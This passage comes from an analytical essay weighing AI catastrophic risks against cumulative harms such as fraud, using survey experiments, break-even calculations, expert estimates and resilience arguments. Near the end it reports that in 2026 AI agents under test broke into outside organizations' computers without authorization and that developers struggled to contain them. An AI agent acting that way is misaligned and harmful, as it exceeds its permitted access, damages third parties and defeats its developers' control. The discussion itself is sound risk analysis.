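| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so "significant" here means significant after correcting for the number of tests. The headlines made existential risks seem somewhat more plausible. Distraction from immediate harms would appear as negative figures in the last three rows, but only one of the six is negative.

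That exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). That alone is not a reason to dismiss it, but the fall did not recur in the larger third study, whose published result implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points. A small fall is therefore possible, but one as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

In the third study, people in every group thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential risks and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because an existential risk could end humanity. Some participants may have given both the highest rating, or may not have taken the question literally.

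The experiments are good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't stop people from caring about bias or job losses. But they tested the effect of five more headlines on people who had already lived through more than a year of news about AI, and years of coverage could have a different effect. Hoes also described the result a little more cautiously than the paper's title does, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

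The bigger limitation is that participants can give both kinds of harm a 9, while a legislature has to divide limited time between bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the experiments count against the idea that individuals are distracted from other harms, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' view that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. That could happen even if no voter's opinion changed.

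### Money, staff and laws

The number of laws passed gives little sign that concern about catastrophes has crowded out work on other harms. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots as well as SB 53, its law on catastrophic risks from AI. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states that year, and very few of them concerned catastrophes. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. These counts don't show how much time or political effort each law took, or which bills would have passed if lawmakers had never heard warnings about extinction.

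Charitable funders support work on both kinds of harm. In 2025 a coalition of American foundations promised $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects areas such as jobs, education and democracy. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research that year. These are only two announcements, and they cover different time spans, so they can't show how total charitable funding is divided.

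Even complete figures would be easy to misread. Suppose a foundation raises its AI budget from $10 million to $30 million, while the share for present harms falls from 80% to 40%. Spending on present harms still rises, from $8 million to $12 million. A critic could cite the falling share as evidence that catastrophic risk is distracting the foundation from present harms, and a defender could cite the rising amount as evidence against this. To settle the matter, they would need to know how much the foundation would have spent on present harms if it had never taken up catastrophic risk.

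Companies have cut teams working on present harms and teams working on catastrophic risks. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in early 2023, during much larger layoffs. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, then dissolved the team in 2024, less than a year later. Two cases don't establish a trend, but they suggest that work on present harms may compete with product development at least as much as with work on catastrophes.

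The clearest case of a narrower agenda comes from Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. An official body had explicitly dropped one present harm from its agenda, which is the sort of change that critics feared and that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could not detect. But the institute kept other present harms, such as fraud, and the announcement doesn't show that dread was the reason for the change. The government also wanted AI to speed up economic growth, and it may have thought that other regulators should handle bias.

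Defining AI safety narrowly can also crowd out other harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define the field as exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm, and argues against a sharp boundary. If a funder uses the narrow definition, a project on biased hiring software can't win an "AI safety" grant, even if the funder's staff are very worried about bias. Whether this matters depends on whether the project can get money under another name.

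Distraction may be most plausible in news coverage, but the evidence there is limited too. Roe and Perkins, in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, examined 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and found a mixed and sometimes paradoxical picture of AI. Nearly all of that period preceded the statement on extinction, so the headlines can't show whether the statement displaced other stories.

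### Which harms move people to act

Some people who take extinction seriously think campaigners should talk about it less. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) support strong rules against catastrophic AI risks but argue that everyday harms are a better way to win public support for them. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that 60% were worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. When asked about losing control of AI, about 60% of people in various polls also say they are concerned.

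Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which worries would lead to action. Participants answered 15 questions, each showing four messages, and picked the messages that would most and least compel them to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last.

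This method forces people to choose, which is an advantage over ratings that let them call everything important. But it gives only relative scores, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. The test also didn't require anyone to sign anything. The wording of individual messages mattered too, since a single unpopular one pulled down the average for mental health. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about their jobs rarely saw jobs as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

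Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to dangers outside their experience. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI. If they are right that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, fear of extinction may lead people to ignore the danger instead of demanding action. The better result for weapons fits the idea that people struggle to relate to unfamiliar dangers, because people can already picture what weapons can do.

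Online searches show that a chronic harm can be vivid. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement, while searches about AI and suicide rose sharply in August 2025 after news reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at about the same time. People could easily imagine the death of one named teenager, much as they can a shark attack.

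Vivid stories make harms easier to recall, so availability can direct attention toward present harms as well as catastrophes. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using such stories to raise interest in AI policy "regardless of how common they may be". This may work for campaigning, but it is a poor way to decide which harms deserve the most money. An official who discounts fear of extinction because films have made it vivid should be equally careful with a harm that one news story has made vivid.

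They hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to broader safeguards. For example, a campaign about chatbots and suicide might produce mandatory testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this with the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental movement. If this works, the two kinds of harm would compete less than critics fear, because the same auditors and rules could deal with both.

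Trippenbach and colleagues warn that the plan could also fail if politicians stop at parental controls for chatbots or content warnings, which could calm the public without giving anyone the ability to test a dangerous model. In that case, attention to a present harm would have distracted from catastrophes, which is the reverse of the usual complaint.

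## Comparing AI catastrophes with cumulative AI harms

AI priorities could be wrong even if fear played no part in setting them. One way to check them is to compare the expected loss from an AI catastrophe with the cumulative harm from AI. The probability of a catastrophe is unknown, but a break-even calculation can show how likely one would have to be for its expected loss to equal the cumulative harm.

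Suppose that small harms from AI cost a total of C dollars a year, and that a catastrophe would cost L dollars. Their expected losses are equal when the yearly probability of the catastrophe is C/L. If C is $20 billion, a $200 billion catastrophe would need a probability of 10% a year, or about one every ten years, to match the small harms. A $20 trillion catastrophe, equivalent to two million deaths at $10 million per life, would need a probability of only 0.1% a year, or about one every thousand years. Someone who puts preventing a catastrophe first because of its expected loss must therefore believe that its yearly probability is at least C/L.

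### How much fraud AI causes

People reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). But most of these losses have no known connection with AI. The FBI labeled 22,364 of about a million complaints as AI-related, and they accounted for $893 million, or 4.3% of the losses.

The AI-related complaints averaged about $40,000 in losses, nearly twice the average for all complaints. That doesn't show that AI makes fraud more lucrative. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and such scams average about $118,000 per complaint whether or not the complaint mentions AI.

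The 4.3% could be too low, as the FBI acknowledges, because victims often can't tell that a voice or a message came from a machine. Many victims also never report the crime. But the figure could also overstate what AI caused, because criminals could have stolen some of the money without it. If they would have taken half of it anyway, AI caused about 2% of the reported losses. If criminals used AI in frauds that made up half of all reported losses, and it raised their takings from those frauds by a fifth, it caused about 8%. We don't have the data to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

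Worldwide losses are far larger. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime, including online fraud, costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate scales up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, then adds $100 billion for spending on defense.

To allow for crimes that the American survey left out, they assumed that it covered 30% of cybercrime against individuals, although they also report that the share had fallen to 14% by 2024. Using 14% would raise estimated losses to individuals from about $200 billion to more than $400 billion. Their interval is so wide that the total would still fall within it.

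The table shows the break-even probabilities for three values of C.

| Yearly cost of small harms | What it covers | Tie with a $200 billion catastrophe | Tie with a $20 trillion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9 billion | Losses the FBI labeled as AI-related | 0.45% | 0.0045% |
| $20.9 billion | All losses reported to the FBI center | 10.4% | 0.10% |
| $100 billion | A 20% rise in cybercrime worldwide | 50% | 0.5% |

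Someone who thinks a $20 trillion catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year should consider it a larger problem than the small harms in every row, and someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 should conclude the opposite. The exact cost of fraud affects this comparison only for people whose estimates fall between those two.

Fraud is also only one of the small harms. C should include lost jobs, discrimination and deaths, but nobody has a reliable total. At $10 million per death, 1,000 separate deaths a year would add $10 billion to C.

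Even a good total wouldn't show where to spend the next dollar. Suppose that a testing program costs $1 billion a year and would remove a tenth of the risk of a $20 trillion catastrophe. It breaks even if the yearly chance of that catastrophe is:

$1 billion / ($20 trillion × 0.1) = 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000

An anti-fraud program with the same budget would have to prevent $1 billion of losses a year, more than the total losses the FBI labeled as AI-related. The program could still be worthwhile if it also stopped ordinary fraud.

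### Where the probabilities come from

No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers cannot estimate how often one occurs from past cases. They can instead divide the path to a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. Halstead and Righetti (2026) did this in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* for programs that spread between computers and destroy data. They considered how many attackers would have the skill to build such a worm, how many would want to, and how much damage it would do, drawing on past worms and a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters.

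Critics can dispute one step of such a model without rejecting the rest, which makes it more useful than a single probability of disaster. But Halstead and Righetti report that few published models explain how AI's cyber capabilities might cause harm. For most AI risks, the available probabilities are experts' opinions.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected such opinions from 272 experts in 37 countries. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

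Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, the worst of which was catastrophic, for each of 24 kinds of risk, from privacy violations to weapons. They considered the five years to 2030 and assumed that companies and governments would add no new measures against AI risks. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false information. When experts assumed that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

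These alarming figures are based on a definition of catastrophe that is broader than it sounds. An outcome counted if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or similarly large damage to things like democracy or privacy. At $10 million per life, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, which is a hundred times the financial threshold.

The losses also don't have to come from a single event. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, AI would need to cause only 4% of the five-year total of $2.5 trillion to reach $100 billion. The FBI's share of 4.3% would be enough if it held worldwide and measured losses caused by AI. Millions of small frauds could therefore qualify as a catastrophe. Some experts may not have read the question this way, because the scale also described losses of that size as "economic collapse". The answers don't separate the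 probability of sudden mass death from that of accumulated losses, so we can't simply insert them into the break-even formula.

### How far to trust the experts

The experts were specialists in AI risk. About 45% of those who named an employer worked at universities, and 4% worked at companies developing the most advanced AI. Some volunteered, and 20% of the 826 people invited through trackable channels took part. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People often study a danger because they already consider it serious, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the estimates.

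An average can also hide disagreement among experts. If nine experts put a risk at 2% and a tenth puts it at 90%, the average is nearly 11%, a figure none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

Adding up the risks would also be wrong. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). Few respondents probably believe the chance is that high. Saeri and colleagues point out that the risks are probably correlated and that they did not ask respondents about the combined chance.

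Forecasters with good records usually give lower probabilities than specialists do. Estimates from earlier forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these were for much larger disasters that would kill about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms. That is reasonable for such a hard question, but it isn't close enough to settle priorities. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, and a tenth of that is about 0.2%. For a $200 billion catastrophe, the break-even probability using the FBI's figure for AI-related losses is 0.45%, which is between those two annual probabilities.

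MIT's website *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable. This is true if the estimate is right. The British limit for an accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year, about a hundredth of the estimated yearly risk. But regulators usually apply such limits to risks that engineers have analyzed in some detail. The survey is good evidence that many specialists are seriously worried about gradual harms as well as sudden ones, but weak evidence that any particular probability is 10% rather than 1%.

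### Small harms that end in collapse

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that it can be a mistake to treat small harms and catastrophes as separate, as this comparison has so far. She contrasts accumulative catastrophes, which build up from smaller harms, with decisive ones, which come from a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

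In her account, an accumulative catastrophe develops in four steps. First, AI causes local damage, such as a wave of fraud or a faulty trading program. The damage then spreads through connections between economic, political and military systems. Next, the harms reinforce one another, as when surveillance provokes resistance and the government responds with more surveillance. Finally, society passes a threshold beyond which a fairly small shock can cause a collapse.

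Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imaginary world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals can get into important networks through poorly secured household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

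One objection is that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but also that connected societies can recover, partly because vaccines and expertise spread too.

Another objection is that the process is too complicated to predict. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because it matches how societies work and shows what to monitor. That is a good reason to collect data, but she accepts that the monitoring systems need a lot of development. Until they exist, it will be hard to distinguish a society near its threshold from one that merely has many problems.

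How much the accumulation matters in this scenario is also unclear. A blackout across three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy society. To support the hypothesis, one would have to show that a healthy society could survive the same attack and a weakened one could not. This particular chain of events is also unlikely, as any long chain is, though many others could lead to the same result.

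A simple calculation shows what the hypothesis would change. Suppose that a severe shock has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that a healthy society has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to recover from it. The yearly chance of collapse is then 1 in 100,000. If small AI harms raise the chance of failing to recover to 1 in 50, the yearly chance of collapse rises to 1 in 5,000, even though shocks are no more common. With a loss of $20 trillion, the increase in expected loss is:

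(1/5,000 − 1/100,000) × $20 trillion = $3.8 billion a year

If these numbers are right, C should be $3.8 billion higher. The comparison still works, but part of the catastrophe's expected loss now counts as a reason to reduce the small harms.

### The polycrisis model

Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe a more general process in *Global polycrisis* (2024). A polycrisis is a set of crises in several global systems that are linked in ways that make the world's prospects much worse. In their model, slow stresses such as rising debt or inequality make a system less stable. A sudden trigger then pushes it into crisis, and the crisis spreads. Crises in two systems can be linked because both systems are under the same stress, because one crisis sets off the other, or because each keeps making the other worse.

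For example, many governments had borrowed heavily during the pandemic before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The war raised food and fuel prices, which did more damage in countries that already had trouble paying their debts.

The philosopher Adam Bales proposed a polycrisis model for AI. AI could be a slow stress, for example by putting people out of work, or a trigger, such as a failure in software that many banks use. It could also connect systems that used to fail separately. Unlike Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, the model doesn't require AI to be the main cause or the result to be permanent collapse. This makes it more plausible, but also makes it harder to say how much of the damage AI caused.

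The historian Niall Ferguson has dismissed polycrisis as just history happening. The criticism is fair when people use the word for any period with several problems at once. A useful model has to identify the connections between problems and estimate their strength. It also has to include connections that reduce harm, because someone who looks only for those that increase it will always conclude that the world is close to collapse. For example, measures against Covid-19 nearly eliminated seasonal influenza for a year.

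### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should prepare to withstand many kinds of harm instead of organizing policy around particular catastrophes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society slowly, giving people time to adapt, because organizations take years to change how they work. They also consider estimates of catastrophic risk too unreliable to guide policy.

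Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about restrictions on who may build or release powerful models. These would concentrate AI in a few companies, so a flaw in one model could affect everyone, and fewer outsiders would be able to find it. The restrictions may not stop misuse either, because a thief's request for a convincing business email can look the same as anyone else's. Spam filters and banks have more context, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defenses there. They also favor incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, all of which would be useful whether or not the worst forecasts are right.

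Their case is strongest when one measure reduces both kinds of harm. Suppose better security at banks and hospitals costs $1 billion a year. It prevents $600 million of fraud and lowers the yearly chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 50,000, which is worth another $400 million. The program would look wasteful if only one of these benefits were counted, but it breaks even when both are.

But resilience requires survivors and enough time to respond. A hospital can restore its files after a cyberattack, but nobody can reverse the deaths from an engineered epidemic, and infections can multiply before officials notice the first cases. It makes sense to test a model for such risks before releasing it. Testing doesn't have to restrict who may build models, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to concentrating power applies much less to it.

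Slow adoption is also less reassuring when the users are criminals. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it relies on a new model, while a fraudster can start using one the same day. Governments also often fail to pay for resilience. Pandemic preparedness, for example, is underfunded. The argument for relying on resilience is convincing for fraud and ordinary influence operations. For harms that spread quickly and can't be undone, resilience is a good backup, but it is risky to rely on it instead of prevention.

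### What the intrusions of 2026 show

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when we don't know whether its true probability is zero but could find out with more evidence. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organizations' computers without authorization during tests, and more than one developer reported such intrusions. It is therefore no longer speculative that agents can attack real systems their developers never meant them to.

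How much this should raise anyone's estimate of a catastrophe depends on how surprising it was. Suppose that an analyst is undecided between a view on which AI is very dangerous and one on which the danger is small. She thinks that intrusions like these were 90% likely on the first view and 60% likely on the second, since software often misbehaves in tests. Bayes' rule then gives the first view a probability of:

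(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

The evidence raises her estimate from 50% to 60%. Someone who had been sure that agents would never do this should change their mind much more.

The intrusions provide little evidence about mass casualties, because entering a computer network doesn't by itself kill anyone. To cause many deaths, an attacker would also have to control physical equipment, defeat the backups and keep services down while engineers tried to restore them. Matthew van der Merwe concludes in a July 2026 report, summarized in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, that a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would have to leave around 100 million people without electricity for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

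The intrusions are even weaker evidence about biological weapons, because someone would still have to produce a pathogen and release it. They are good evidence that agents can break into computers and that developers have difficulty containing them, but a claim about millions of deaths also needs evidence for the remaining steps.

### AI compared with nuclear power and terrorism

AI differs in important ways from nuclear power and terrorism, the most obvious precedents for judging whether fear has distorted AI priorities.

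| | Nuclear power | Terrorism | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of record | About 70 years, with two very large accidents | Thousands of deadly attacks since 1968 | A few years for today's kinds of systems |
| Room for losses to grow | Limited by the material in a reactor, though the limit may be high | Limited by the number of people within reach of a conventional attack | Potentially very large if AI helps to create something that spreads |
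| Reversibility | Owners can close a reactor, but land can stay contaminated for decades | Deaths are permanent, but societies usually recover | Developers can withdraw a model unless someone has copied it, and extinction would be permanent |
| Harmful substitute for precaution | Burning coal | Driving instead of flying | Using less carefully built models, or losing AI's benefits |

AI's safety record is even less informative than its length suggests, because developers replace their models every few months, while a nuclear reactor stays much the same over twenty years of safe operation. A safe year with one AI model is therefore limited evidence about a more capable successor.

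How far the losses could grow matters more. The case against closing Germany's reactors was strong because an accident would have had to kill an implausible number of people to outweigh the deaths from coal. No similar limit applies if AI helps someone design a contagious disease. That risk is more like the risk of epidemics, whose death tolls have a heavy tail, than the risk of a bombing. But most AI failures don't spread this way, and a mistake in one company's hiring software can't affect another company unless both use the same model. An analyst therefore has to identify the physical or digital process that would make losses multiply.

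Precaution about AI can also cause harm, though the substitute is harder to identify than coal or driving. Delaying a useful medical system could cost lives. Strict safeguards could also drive users to a less careful developer. Suppose that one company's model has a 0.2% yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe, in proportion to how much people use it. A safeguard would halve the risk, but a rival's model is five times as risky as the original. If s is the share of use that moves to the rival, the safeguard stops helping when:

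0.1% × (1 − s) + 1% × s = 0.2%

The answer is about 11%, which could be too optimistic because people who want to build weapons have more reason to switch models than people who want help with homework. If 1% of users leave but they include most of the dangerous ones, the safeguard may do little good. This is a reason to have rules that apply to all developers, but a poor reason to have no safeguards, since a determined criminal who has to switch to a weaker model may still fail.

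### Whether chronic harms can wait

People who put catastrophes first sometimes argue that smaller harms can wait because everyone can see them and correct them later. A wrongly denied loan can lead to an appeal and a new rule, whereas extinction leaves nobody to learn from it. This argument is a sound reason to act early against irreversible harms, but it justifies postponing work on smaller harms only if they are in fact visible and correctable.

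AI's effect on fraud is hard to detect. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that existing data are too incomplete to show directly whether AI has increased cybercrime. At their central estimate, AI could add $100 billion a year to the damage without a clear change in the totals. They suggest tracking other evidence, such as AI-generated code in malicious software, criminals' discussions of the tools they use, and changes in whom fraud operations hire. This tracking has to begin before the harm becomes large so that there is a baseline for comparison.

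A harm can also go uncorrected even when it is obvious to its victims. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey rated AI users and the affected public as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for reducing them to developers, governments and other rule-makers. A company that knows about a harm may still have little reason to fix it if the harm falls on other people.

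Correcting a harm usually prevents more of it but doesn't undo past losses. People over 60 reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, and a better law in 2030 won't restore the savings of those who never got their money back. If a program could cut the $20.9 billion a year in reported losses by a tenth, delaying it for five years would cost more than $10 billion even if fraud stopped growing, and reported losses rose by 26% in 2025. If the same program worked only on losses that the FBI labeled as AI-related, it would save about $450 million over five years, so the case for urgency depends heavily on how broadly it works.

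Waiting may still be right if the money or staff would prevent a larger expected loss elsewhere. Some specialists in biological weapons would be of little use against fraud, so there is no reason to move them. But a developer that postpones work on a small harm should be able to say who is measuring it and what level of damage would lead the company to act. If nobody is measuring the harm, the developer is only guessing that people can correct it later.
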